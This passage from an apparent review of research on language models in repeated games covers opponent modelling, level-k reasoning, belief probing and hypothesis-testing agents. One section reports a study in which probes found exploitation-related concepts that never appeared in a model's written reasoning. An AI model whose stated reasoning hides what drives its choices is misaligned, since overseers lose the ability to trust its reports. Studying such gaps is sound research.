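The prompt improved all three models' scores by a wide margin, but Gemini still scored below the average of 25 that a player tossing a coin earns against any employer, and DeepSeek only matched it. Forecast accuracy followed the same pattern, with GPT-4.1 above chance, DeepSeek about at chance and Gemini below it. Better forecasting therefore cannot fully explain the improvement. Under the standard prompt, DeepSeek shirked in 99% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 95%, which an employer that tracks its employee can easily punish. Asking for a forecast broke this habit, which was enough to gain many points even if the forecast was no better than a guess.

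Sohail and colleagues then fitted four models: reward learning, fictitious play, influence play, and one that works with a fixed probability and learns nothing. The next table compares the real choices with those the best-fitting model made when it played whole games.

| Player | Best-fitting model | Rounds worked: real, simulated | Rounds switched: real, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reward learning | 1%, 66% | 0%, 7% |
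| GPT-4.1 | Reward learning | 5%, 59% | 4%, 9% |
| DeepSeek, social chain-of-thought | Fictitious play | 40%, 34% | 39%, 40% |
| Gemini, social chain-of-thought | Influence play | 23%, 26% | 22%, 29% |
| GPT-4.1, social chain-of-thought | Influence play | 47%, 44% | 70%, 69% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34%, 32% | 53%, 43% |
| People | Influence play | 34%, 35% | 46%, 48% |

(With the standard prompt, no learning model predicted Gemini's choices better than the fixed probability.)

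Reward learning fails badly for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 with the standard prompt. When a reward-learning model is given DeepSeek's real history before each prediction, it can predict shirking because DeepSeek shirked in almost every round. When the model plays by itself, the employer punishes shirking and the simulated player learns to work, which DeepSeek never did. Reward learning was the best of the candidate models, but DeepSeek's actual play looks more like a fixed habit.

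The failure for GPT-5 is smaller but involves frequent switching, the behaviour that distinguishes an influence player. Simulated influence play matches how often GPT-5 works and what it earns, but not how often it switches. The simulations met the researchers' standard on all three measures only for people and for GPT-4.1 with social chain-of-thought. That standard required nearly all simulated averages to fall within 5 percentage points of the real one.

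Influence play predicted people's choices only slightly better than the fixed-probability model. It improved the total log probability by 60 nats, with a standard error of 26, over about 10,000 choices. On average, it gave each choice a probability about 0.6% higher in relative terms. For GPT-5, the figure is about 8%.

Influence play was also the best model for Gemini with social chain-of-thought, even though Gemini's forecasts were worse than chance. A player can therefore appear to use second-order reasoning and still misjudge its opponent.

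### Opponents that reason at different levels

In their second experiment, Sohail and colleagues used rock-paper-scissors programs at levels 0, 1 and 2, based on the CHASE model, as opponents. People played 40 rounds against each program. Language models played separate 40-round games, and the researchers combined three of these, one per level, into an artificial participant for the fitting. They labelled the moves J, Q and Z because language models favour certain moves under the usual names.

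| Player | Change in payoff per round for each extra opponent level | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.06 | ToMk |
| People | −0.03 | CHASE |
| DeepSeek, social chain-of-thought | −0.12 | Fictitious play |
| DeepSeek | −0.23 | CHASE |

GPT-5 scored higher than every other group at every level and was the only one to improve as the opponent became more sophisticated. The model that best fitted its choices, ToMk, also simulates opponents at several levels, but it adjusts its confidence in each level by a simpler rule than CHASE does. CHASE fitted GPT-5's choices equally well and ranked below ToMk only because it has more parameters.

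Sohail and colleagues used CHASE to estimate which level each player was using from round to round. Leaving out the 45% of rounds in which no level was clearly favoured, GPT-5 mostly played one level above its opponent, as it should, against all three kinds of opponent. People did so clearly only against level 0. The estimated maximum depth was level 3, the depth needed to outthink a level-2 opponent, for 174 of the 188 artificial GPT-5 participants but only 80 of the 184 people. The human figure varies between experiments, though. Buergi and colleagues used the same kind of opponents and estimated a maximum of level 3 for 79% of their participants.

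Social chain-of-thought did not change DeepSeek's overall payoff, but it made the results depend less on the opponent's level. DeepSeek did better against deeper opponents and worse against simpler ones, by roughly the same amount. The best-fitting model changed from CHASE, which adapts its depth, to fictitious play, which does not. In the inspection game, the same prompt had moved DeepSeek's best fit towards a more sophisticated model.

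### Conflicting estimates of depth

Sohail and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 reasons about its opponent's reasoning and adjusts how deeply it does so. Wang and colleagues classify GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, as level 1. Because the two models are similar, other differences between the experiments may explain the different conclusions and are worth examining first.

Seven of the 15 opponent programs in Wang and colleagues' study do not model the focal agent, so deeper reasoning gains nothing against them. The other eight are level 1, and a player would need level-2 reasoning to predict their predictions. But the program selected to describe GPT-5.1's play used a single set of parameters for all 15 opponents. If GPT-5.1 occasionally reasoned at level 2 against the adaptive programs, such a simple program could fail to capture it. GPT-5.1's modest results against the hardest adaptive programs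 suggest that it rarely used level-2 reasoning successfully.

The lists of candidate models also differed. Sohail and colleagues' list for rock-paper-scissors includes two models with several levels of reasoning, but none that separately counts what the opponent plays after each of its own moves. Such counts can be enough to beat a level-2 opponent. For example, a level-2 program might expect the agent to counter the program's latest move. After playing paper, it expects scissors and plays rock. After rock, it expects paper and plays scissors, and after scissors, it expects rock and plays paper. It therefore cycles through paper, rock and scissors, like one of the easiest programs in Wang and colleagues' study. A player with the nine-entry opponent model of Gemini 2.5 could learn this cycle and beat the program without considering its beliefs.

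The level-2 program that GPT-5 faced was probably less regular, since CHASE also gives weight to earlier moves and adds noise. But if GPT-5 found part of such a pattern in the ten rounds it could see, that would help explain why it did better against deeper opponents. Fitting only recursive models could then misclassify pattern detection as level-3 reasoning. AlphaEvolve could in principle have produced a recursive program for GPT-5.1, but it favoured simple code, which made this less likely. Fitting both sets of candidate models to both sets of games would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of candidates.

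The comparisons with people also differ in what participants were told about their opponent. Sohail and colleagues told participants they were playing a real person, while Brockbank and Vul told theirs that the opponent's strategy was fixed. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, found that such instructions can determine who wins. Their participants beat sophisticated artificial opponents when they believed they were playing one another, but lost when they believed they were gambling as in a casino.

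### Different methods, identical choices

The main objection to this method is that a model can fit a player's choices well without describing how the player makes them. Even an unlimited number of choices cannot always distinguish a player that models its opponent from one that does not. Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors uses Brown's original version of fictitious play. Another tracks the average payoff each of its own actions would have earned over all past rounds and picks the action with the highest average. The second player does not forecast the opponent's moves, but its average for scissors is the share of rounds in which the opponent played paper minus the share in which it played rock. This equals the first player's expected payoff for scissors. The same holds for the other moves, so both players always make the same choice. The second player's rule is experience-weighted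 attraction with δ equal to 1 and equal weight on all rounds.

Wang and colleagues accept the objection. They present their programs as hypotheses that predict behaviour well and that other methods can test, not as descriptions of how the players really decide. As support, they report that most of the well-fitting programs for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro include opponent modelling, but this means that some predicted well without it. The search may also have favoured opponent modelling, because they prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as an expert in behavioural game theory and draw on the scientific literature, where opponent models are common. They propose examining the internal activity of language models for signs of the mechanisms in the fitted programs.

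Sohail and colleagues answer that simulating whole games at least exposes models that predict well for the wrong reasons, as with DeepSeek in the inspection game. They concede that the failures limit what one can infer about the players' reasoning, and that they cannot give a mechanistic explanation for language models whose internal workings are not public. Their data give another reason for caution, because players that more often chose the right level, according to CHASE, did not earn significantly more in any group. If the estimated levels measured how well players understood their opponents, one would expect a stronger link with earnings.

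Evidence other than choices can narrow the possibilities. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, combine people's reported strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their beliefs about others' strategies, and classify a substantial fraction of participants as level 1 or level 2. When players state their beliefs, a researcher can check whether their strategies are good responses to those beliefs, instead of having to infer the beliefs from the strategies.

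## Predicting an opponent, forming beliefs about it and acting on them

Players that reason differently can make the same choices, so researchers also ask agents to predict the opponent's next action, give them information they would otherwise have to infer, or, for language models, examine their internal activity. These methods help distinguish an agent that misjudges its opponent from one that judges it correctly but still chooses badly.

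### From the history to the payoff

Xie and colleagues break each round down into a chain:

history → forecast → best response → action → payoff.

The agent uses the history to estimate how likely the opponent is to take each action. It works out which of its own actions would earn the most if that forecast were right, takes an action and receives a payoff. The completed round then becomes part of the history. A language model may not go through these steps in order, or at all, but the experimenter can measure something at each step.

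The game is hide-and-seek with two actions, 0 and 1. The seeker earns 1 if both players choose the same action and loses 1 if they don't, and the hider gets the opposite. If the opponent chooses action 1 with probability q, the seeker expects 2q − 1 from action 1 and 1 − 2q from action 0. The seeker's best response therefore depends only on whether q is above or below one half.

The opponents are programs, so the experimenters know q exactly in every round. They use three scores, where q̂ is the agent's forecast of q:

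- *Squared error* is (q̂ − q)², the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability.
- The *Brier score* is (q̂ − y)², where y is 1 if the opponent actually chose action 1 and 0 if it didn't. It also works for opponents whose probabilities nobody knows, such as people.
- *Expected one-step regret* is the expected payoff of the best action minus that of the chosen action, both calculated from q. It ignores any effect on the opponent's later play.

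The next table shows these scores for a seeker that plays the best response to its forecast when q is 0.8.

| Forecast | Squared error | Expected Brier score | Action | Expected payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.036 | 0.196 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.096 | 0.256 | 0 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

In a game with two actions, an agent can play perfectly with poor forecasts, as long as they fall on the right side of one half. Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same action and the same payoff, but lowering the forecast from 0.51 to 0.49 switches the action and reverses the payoff. Even a forecast that matches the opponent's true probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.16 here, because the opponent's move is partly random.

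### How each link can fail

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for acting consistently with them. Afterwards, its stated best action followed from its forecast, and its final action from its stated best action, more than 99% of the time. But its forecasts were less accurate than a constant forecast of 0.5, with a mean squared error of 0.117 compared with 0.078, and it lost about 4 points per match.

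An untrained version of the same model failed one step later, when choosing a response to its prediction. It had to state the opponent's next action, then its own best action, then its final action. When the model was the hider, its stated best action was the right response to its prediction in 959 of 1,000 rounds. When it was the seeker, its stated best action was right in only 394 rounds. In the other 606, it chose to avoid the action it had predicted, as a hider should. Better predictions would not have helped it as seeker, because it mostly responded to them incorrectly. GPT-4 had shown a similar gap between prediction and choice in the single-game experiment by Fan and colleagues.

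The last link depends partly on luck. If q is 0.8, a seeker that correctly chooses action 1 still loses one round in five.

Payoffs can rise while predictions get worse. After another kind of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B's loss as seeker shrank from 13.7 to 4.3 points per match, but the share of opponent moves it predicted correctly fell from 70% to 60%. With only six matches, this is more an illustration than a reliable estimate.

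*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) calls predicting another agent *literal theory of mind* and adapting to it *functional theory of mind*. It argues that neither implies the other and describes a trained reasoning model that was better at adapting than at predicting.

### Better play without better forecasts

Xie and colleagues had each model play 20 matches of 50 rounds against each opponent in their main live tests. They gave the model the rules, its role and the full history, but did not tell it what kind of opponent it faced.

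Three opponents, called ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2, hold explicit beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. ToM0 estimates how likely the focal agent is to choose each action, much as fictitious play does. ToM1 models the focal agent as a ToM0 learner, and ToM2 considers that it could be either a ToM0 or a ToM1 learner. For these three, the experimenters also know b, the probability the opponent assigns to the focal agent choosing action 1. The other opponents are a biased random player, a simple reward learner, and a player that repeats its action after a win and switches after a loss.

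A player that chooses by coin toss earns 0 points on average, but several of the language models lost to ToM2 by a clear margin. Larger size did not prevent these losses. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points per match as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0 as seeker and 16.1 as hider.

Models then had to state the opponent's strategy, its next action and their own best action before moving, an extended form of social chain-of-thought. This raised GPT-5.4's payoff against ToM2 by 9.0 points per match as hider but made no clear difference as seeker. Against the opponent that switches after losses, it lowered Qwen2.5-32B's payoff by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider. That opponent's next move follows from the result of the last round, so a model can do well against it without a separate forecast, and a wrong forecast can only make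 its play worse.

Training on examples of good play had a larger effect. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on recorded rounds, each labelled with the best reply to the opponent's actual move. Before training, it lost 13.5 points per match to ToM2 as seeker and 14.4 as hider. Afterwards, it won 2.3 points as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider. The skill did not carry over to every opponent. Against GPT-5.4, the trained model won 1.9 points per match as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider.

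The researchers used a fixed-history test to check whether such training also improves forecasts. Models estimated the probability of the opponent's next action and what the opponent believed about the focal agent.

One test used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give the longer, structured answers and had also improved in live play against ToM2. Its mean squared error in predicting the opponent's next action was 0.131, better than the untrained model's 0.168 but much worse than the 0.052 of a constant forecast. Its reports of the opponent's belief were also less accurate than a constant answer, with an error of 0.016 compared with 0.011. The test covered only six short matches and asked its questions in a different format from live play, so the model may still have made better use of the history when choosing actions. But the test provided no evidence that the higher payoffs came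 from an accurate picture of the opponent.

### Withholding and supplying information

Xie and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the opponent's true action probabilities. The prompt included a *specification* of the opponent: its type, its parameter settings, the layout of its internal state and its starting values. The prompt did not include the opponent's current state or the rules for updating it. Training reduced the squared error on new matches from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for a constant forecast.

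The model depended heavily on this specification. On a new set of matches, its error was 0.012 with the specification and 0.052 without it, although the history and correct answers were the same in both cases. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model had to infer what kind of opponent it faced.

Training partly explains this. The researchers trained two copies further on the same examples, but removed the specification from half of one copy's prompts. When tested without the specification, that copy had an error of 0.034, compared with 0.049 for the other. Its forecasts improved for ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse for ToM0, and against ToM2 it was still not clearly better than a constant forecast. Nobody has tested whether these gains carry over to live play.

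GPT-5.4 had a similar weakness without any special training. It saw histories of up to nine rounds but was not told the opponent's type or rules. Its forecasts had an error of about 0.06, and also asking it to report the opponent's belief made no clear difference. Its belief reports were less accurate than giving the same answer every time. A predictor trained on many similar matches reached an error of 0.019 from the same observations, so the histories contained useful evidence, at least for a predictor with experience of these opponents.

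The calculations were not the obstacle, because GPT-5.4 could do them when the prompt contained the exact rules and starting values. It updated the opponent's state round by round and came within 0.001 of the true action probability in 52 of 54 forecasts. The opponents included ToM2, whose state consists of 37 numbers.

The researchers then varied only the belief given to the model. For 54 decisions from six matches, they put either GPT-5.4's own estimate of b or the true value into the prompt. GPT-5.4 chose the best action 36 times (66.7%) with its own estimate and 52 times (96.3%) with the true value. The true value also reduced its forecast error from 0.043 to 0.015 and its regret by 0.187 points per decision. Spread over the 16 additional correct choices, the reduction in regret is about 0.6 points each, so not all of the corrected mistakes were between actions with nearly equal payoffs.

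As a control, Xie and colleagues supplied beliefs taken from other histories. True beliefs reduced regret by 0.296 compared with these, so the content of the beliefs mattered, not just the presence of an extra number. However, they accept that a simple rule would be enough to act on a correct belief. If a hider expects the seeker to choose action 1, it will probably choose action 0, so the seeker should also choose action 0. GPT-5.4 could use the belief when given it, but had much more difficulty inferring it from the history.

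### Naming a rule and applying it

Forecasting an opponent's next move from the history can involve first identifying the opponent's rule, then working out what that rule implies for the next round. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these steps in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, using records of rock-paper-scissors between two programs. The prompt listed every possible strategy. Sixteen chose moves with fixed probabilities, and three copied, beat or lost to the other player's last move.

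Longer records did not help the models. As the record grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 58% to 40% in identifying reactive players and from 72% to 30% in identifying fixed-odds players. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 70% to 42% for reactive players and from 87% to 66% for fixed-odds players. Stronger models maintained their accuracy better but did not improve consistently either, although even ten rounds are ample evidence of a copying player.

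A conventional program that picked the most likely strategy from the list was right every time, at every record length. This is unsurprising at 1,000 rounds, but at 100 rounds independent random draws should have caused some errors. In about a fifth of records that short, a player with odds of 50/25/25 should look more like one with odds of 50/33/17 or 50/17/33. The recorded frequencies were probably closer to their targets than chance would make them. This doesn't explain why the language models got worse with more data.

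The researchers also gave models the true record and asked for a reactive player's next move:

| Model | Correct next moves, player correctly identified | Correct next moves, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 66.7% | 52.5% |

Even when GPT-5-mini had identified the player correctly, it mispredicted three in ten moves, though each rule depends only on the other player's last move. A model that can name an opponent's strategy may therefore still predict its moves poorly.

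In another test, models identified the players and then wrote a continuation of 1,000 rounds. They could get the strategy wrong and still produce convincing totals, because 42% of the 282 wrongly identified strategies had almost the same frequencies of rock, paper and scissors as the true one. For example, a program that copies a 50/25/25 player also plays about 50/25/25, so counts alone can't distinguish them. DeepSeek Reasoner, the strongest model in this part of the study, followed rules based on two past rounds less reliably than rules based on one, though it still usually identified the player. Because the models chose from a list throughout, the study doesn't measure how well they would discover an unfamiliar rule.

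### Reading beliefs from hidden states

A model's stated forecast may leave out information it has already extracted from the history. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained small predictors, or *probes*, to read facts about a game from the hidden state just before the model chooses an action. If h is this hidden state, the probe computes

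softmax(Wh + c),

where W and c are fitted on games with known answers and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The language model itself does not change. Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's output the model's internal belief.

The researchers tested three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the main experiment, the opponent chose between two actions with fixed odds, and the model saw up to 30 past rounds. Random strategies had produced the moves on both sides, so this was also a fixed-history test. The researchers added The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and has to bluff, and a larger version of Kuhn poker.

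The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of five hidden facts: the opponent's odds, the game's equilibrium, an opponent's card in poker and the identity of the bluffing player. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder, untrained readout.

This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled games, while the models answered without examples. Suppose the opponent played A in the only round so far. If every probability of playing A was equally likely at the start, as it was here, the best estimate is that the opponent plays A two thirds of the time. A model that reports the observed share, 100%, will score badly, but a probe can learn from its training examples to give a more cautious estimate. Some of the difference may therefore come from the probes' training rather than from knowledge that the model failed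 to express.

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information in a form simple enough for later layers to read. It doesn't by itself show that the model computed the information, because the probe might have done so. Sobotka and colleagues checked this by training an equally simple predictor on the raw history and payoffs. It performed at chance for the equilibrium and for the opponent's type in a related task, while the probe did clearly better, which suggests that the model had computed something useful. For the opponent's odds, the simple predictor did almost as well as the probe. Decoding those odds is therefore weak evidence of a more elaborate opponent model, since a linear readout can nearly recover them from a record of past moves.

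A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information. To test that, the researchers added the probe's direction to the hidden state, which should push the model towards a different estimate of the opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices towards the expected ones in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The information therefore influences the action, but only weakly. The model may rely mostly on another representation of the opponent that the probe captures only in part.

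### Drift from Bayesian updating

Sobotka and colleagues also tracked beliefs from round to round. In one prompt, the opponent is one of two types, which play B with probabilities of 0.72 and 0.37. Each time the opponent plays B, the odds that it is the first type should rise by a factor of 0.72 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 1.95, which adds 0.67 to the log odds. From even odds, one B should raise the probability of the first type to 66%. A model that raised it only to 58% would have made half the required change in log odds.

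The researchers use the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*, the correlation across many games between the actual changes in log odds and those that Bayes' rule requires. For the internal beliefs in these games, the coefficient fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. A correlation can stay high even if every change is too small, so they also measured the size of the changes. In Llama, the changes were about the right size in early rounds and too small later. The models' stated beliefs also drifted away from Bayes' rule, so the probes cannot fully explain the drift.

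One possible cause is that the models track the share of rounds in which the opponent has played B instead of adding up evidence. A B in round 20 should change the log odds as much as one in round 2, but it changes that share by only a few percentage points. A belief based on the share would therefore respond less to each new move as the game went on.

### Acting on a decoded belief

To measure how much the models lost by not using this information well, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to each decoded belief about the opponent's odds. In about 95% of games, this response had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play.

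The 95% mostly reflects how often the decoded belief picked out the better action, not how often the models chose the wrong one. The researchers treated a model's play as a mixture of actions, each with some probability. If the better action earns d points more than the other and the model chooses it with probability p, always choosing it would gain (1 − p)d points, which is positive even if p is 0.99.

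The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice, and best responses to its decoded beliefs would have achieved 96% of the remaining improvement.

Part of this loss is unrelated to the opponent. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, so in half of all such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the example prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, choosing B earns 9.6 against A and 7.9 against B, while choosing A earns 4.2 and 4.4. A model that chooses A there has failed to compare payoffs. Separate results for the games in which the best action depends on what the opponent is likely to do would better measure how poorly models act on their beliefs.

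The models also favoured certain action names. Llama often chose A with a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to its internal belief, but it usually chose B with a much lower probability when B was the best response. It still favoured the letter A even when B came first, so the order of the options did not cause the bias. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt reduced this bias but did not reliably raise payoffs across the games.

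GPT-5.4 had benefited much more from supplied beliefs in the hide-and-seek experiment, where the beliefs were true, the payoffs were simpler, and the model could reason before answering. The open models received their own decoded beliefs, including any errors, and had to answer immediately with an action.

Sobotka and colleagues' appendix covers three commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because their hidden states are not public, the tests rely on the beliefs the models state. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, usually gave more accurate estimates, drifted from Bayesian updating more slowly and showed little preference for particular letters.

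GPT-5.4 mini, which did not reason first, usually acted in line with its stated belief in two-action games. A best response to that belief would have improved its expected payoff in only 8.5% of them. In three-action games, the figure rose to 28.1%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 95% for the open models. A figure as low as 8.5% suggests that GPT-5.4 mini usually put all its weight on one action, and the measure then comes closer to counting actual mistakes.

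The gap can be much larger in complicated tasks. *EnactToM* (2026) tests whether agents in a simulated environment can answer questions about each other's beliefs and also coordinate their actions. On its hard tasks, seven leading models averaged 45% on the belief questions, but none completed any task in all three attempts. Gemini-Pro scored 63% on the questions and succeeded in 7% of its individual attempts. Coordination also requires planning and a series of correct actions, so an agent can fail even when it uses what it knows about the others.

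### Beliefs in a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so researchers can follow a belief as it develops within a single round. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) did this in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model of moderate size. The model played 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against five simple programs. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and the prompt contained the last ten.

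The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's strategy and one about the model's own next action. They recorded the probability of each answer. The table compares the results before any reasoning with those after the full trace.

| Opponent | Opponent identified: before, after | Probability of best action: before, after |
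|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2%, 88% | 27%, 83% |
| Always defects | 91%, 96% | 34%, 94% |
| Random | 0%, 26% | 32%, 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10%, 21% | 41%, 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49%, 51% | 71%, 35% |

Against the random opponent, the model usually played well without knowing whom it faced, because defection is the best response to any opponent that doesn't react. Its score against grim trigger is more misleading, because cooperation is the best action until grim trigger retaliates and defection is best from then on. A model that defects early can choose the best action in most of the remaining rounds, yet earn 2 points fewer in each of them than it would have without its first defection.

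The model's belief about the opponent usually settled before its choice of action. Against constant defection, the belief reached its final value about 29% of the way through the trace, and against tit-for-tat about 88%. The action typically settled only at 98%. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in action better than the reverse. Both results are consistent with the belief guiding the action, but the model may simply discuss the opponent before its own move. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that removing some individual sentences strongly affected later ones, but they did not change the belief directly to see whether the action followed.

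They also looked for ideas that never appeared in the written reasoning, using a method that estimates which words the model's internal activity is likely to lead to. In one round against tit-for-tat, the method detected words such as "exploit" 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote anything similar. In 74% of the rounds in which the method detected words about exploitation, those words never appeared in the written reasoning. The test was lenient, since a word counted if it was among the top 20 candidates at any point in a long stretch of reasoning. Still, the written reasoning may omit considerations that affected the model's choice.

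Tit-for-tat was the only opponent against which reasoning made the model play worse. In 94.6% of the rounds that the model ended with the wrong answer about this opponent, it had given the right one earlier in the trace. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe this as abandoning a correct belief. But the model's answers often changed from sentence to sentence, and its first guess was tit-for-tat in about half of all rounds against this opponent. The 94.6% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model knew the right answer.

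In some rounds, the model could not have identified the opponent by reasoning alone. Once both players have defected for ten rounds, the visible record is the same for tit-for-tat, a triggered grim trigger and constant defection. The model increasingly concluded that it faced constant defection and kept defecting. Cooperating once would reveal whether the opponent was tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat would cooperate in the next round. If the opponent never cooperated again, the model would lose only 1 point by trying this.

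## Agents given an explicit opponent model

A language model that plays from a single prompt has to infer the opponent's rule, remember it and respond to it all at once. Some researchers split up this work by writing a program that calls the model several times per round, stores its guesses about the opponent and passes the best guess to the call that chooses the action.

If an agent with an explicit opponent model earns more than the bare language model, the opponent model may not be the cause. The agent also generates far more text before each move, and its prompts contain advice that the bare model never receives. The evidence for any one cause depends on which parts of the agent the researchers removed or replaced.

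### Hypotheses in plain English

Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, tested an agent called *Hypothetical Minds* in rock-paper-scissors. It played 300-round games against the seven non-adaptive programs from Brockbank and Vul's study of people, with GPT-4o handling every step:

1. The agent shows GPT-4o the history and the best earlier guesses, and asks for a hypothesis about the opponent's rule, such as "the opponent counters my last move".
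2. It asks what the opponent will play next under each of the five highest-scoring hypotheses.
3. It picks one hypothesis, asks GPT-4o to predict the opponent's move from it, and plays the counter.
4. After the round, it updates each hypothesis's score V by the reward-learning rule, V ← V + 0.3(r − V), where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one.

Once a hypothesis scores above 0.7, the agent stops generating new ones and uses it until its score falls below 0.7. If no hypothesis qualifies, the agent uses the latest. A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row, which raise its score to 0.3, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. A single wrong prediction lowers even a score of 1 to 0.4, and the programs break their own rules in about a tenth of rounds. The agent therefore often goes back to generating hypotheses when it already has the right one, although two more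 correct predictions would bring a score of 0.4 back above 0.7.

The table shows the agent's win rates, where chance is 33%. In the last two columns, Cross and colleagues gave the agent part or all of the answer.

| Opponent's rule | Full agent | With a hint | Told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simple rules | 74–77% | Still high | Over 80% |
| Copies the agent's last move | Below chance | 47% | Over 80% |
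| Two rules based on whether it won, lost or drew | Slightly above chance | 67% and 72% | Over 80% |
| One rule based on the result and its own previous shift | Chance | – | Still poor |

A wrong opponent model can be worse than none, as happened against the program that copies the agent's last move. GPT-4o often concluded that this program played whatever beats the agent's last move. So after playing rock, the agent expected paper and chose scissors, which lost to the copied rock. Among the GPT-4o versions, only the one without written reasoning beat chance against this program. The full agent did well against it when it used Llama 3 instead of GPT-4o.

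GPT-4o won only 14% to 50% of rounds against the four simplest programs when it had the history and a chain of thought but no hypotheses. This comparison removes both the opponent model and a lot of computation. A more informative comparison used a version of the agent that wrote a new hypothesis every round and acted on it, but never scored hypotheses or carried them over. This version also did much worse than the full agent, so much of the benefit came from checking hypotheses against new rounds and keeping the good ones.

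Keeping one scored hypothesis instead of none produced most of the improvement. Increasing the number from one to nine made almost no difference, even though each extra hypothesis requires another prediction from GPT-4o. This is the study's best evidence that the gain didn't come simply from more computation, but it only covers computation spent on testing more hypotheses.

### Supplying parts of the answer

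When Cross and colleagues told the agent the opponent's rule, it won over 80% of rounds against six of the seven programs, close to the ceiling of about 90%. It did nearly as well when it had to pick the right rule from a list of all seven. The agent could therefore test hypotheses and act on them, but often failed to think of the right one on its own. GPT-5.4 had a similar weakness in Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, where it used supplied beliefs well but inferred them badly. The seventh program was too complicated for the agent even when it knew the rule, which took 352 words to state.

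Making GPT-4o's hypotheses more random lowered its win rates against all the programs it had been beating and didn't raise them against any of the others. Hints about where to look worked much better. For the two programs whose moves depend on the last result, the hint defined the three ways a player can shift from one move to the next and told the agent to watch which shift followed a win, a loss and a draw. This leaves only 27 possible rules, and the agent can find the right one by grouping past rounds by result. A good prompt can thus greatly reduce how much the agent has to infer about an opponent's rule.

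The difficulty may also be specific to older models. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1, given only a prompt and the history, did better than people against the same two programs.

### From predicting a move to choosing a strategy

An agent that always picks the best reply to the opponent's predicted next move will defect against tit-for-tat, however accurate its predictions are. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, found that Hypothetical Minds did this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with twice the usual payoffs. Against their version of tit-for-tat, which always defected in round 10, constant defection earns 28 points, while the best response over the whole game earns 56.

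Their *Reflective Hypothetical Mind*, or RHM, keeps the scored hypotheses and lets the top three vote on the opponent's next move. After each round, it also calculates the agent's regret, holding the opponent's move fixed as external regret does. It then scores each candidate strategy as

(1 − λ) × expected payoff − λ × regret,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. If the current strategy is doing well, RHM keeps it. Otherwise it switches to another candidate or asks the language model for a new one.

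In the reported game against tit-for-tat, RHM returned to cooperation after mutual defection. The formula cannot explain this because it favours defection at every value of λ. Within a single round, defection always has the higher expected payoff and no regret. The cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in GPT-4o's written reflections or the new strategies it proposed.

Liu, Zhang and Wen compared RHM with Hypothetical Minds, plain GPT-4o, and Reflexion, a method in which the model criticises its own past decisions in writing but has no separate opponent model. They ran each game five times.

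| Game | Rounds | Opponents | Highest average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | Four programs, two language models | RHM against three, plain GPT-4o against three |
| Battle of the sexes, where players want to match but prefer different options | 10 | Two programs, two language models | RHM against most |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 20 | Three constant programs, one cycling, one copying | RHM, roughly level with Hypothetical Minds against constant programs |
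| Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among three battlefields | 30 | One cycling program | RHM, with a lead that grew with the number of troops |

In the prisoner's dilemma, plain GPT-4o did best against grim trigger and against both language models, so an opponent model gave no advantage against those opponents. In Colonel Blotto, the number of ways to place the troops rises from 10 with three troops to 28 with six, and only RHM still performed well as the number grew.

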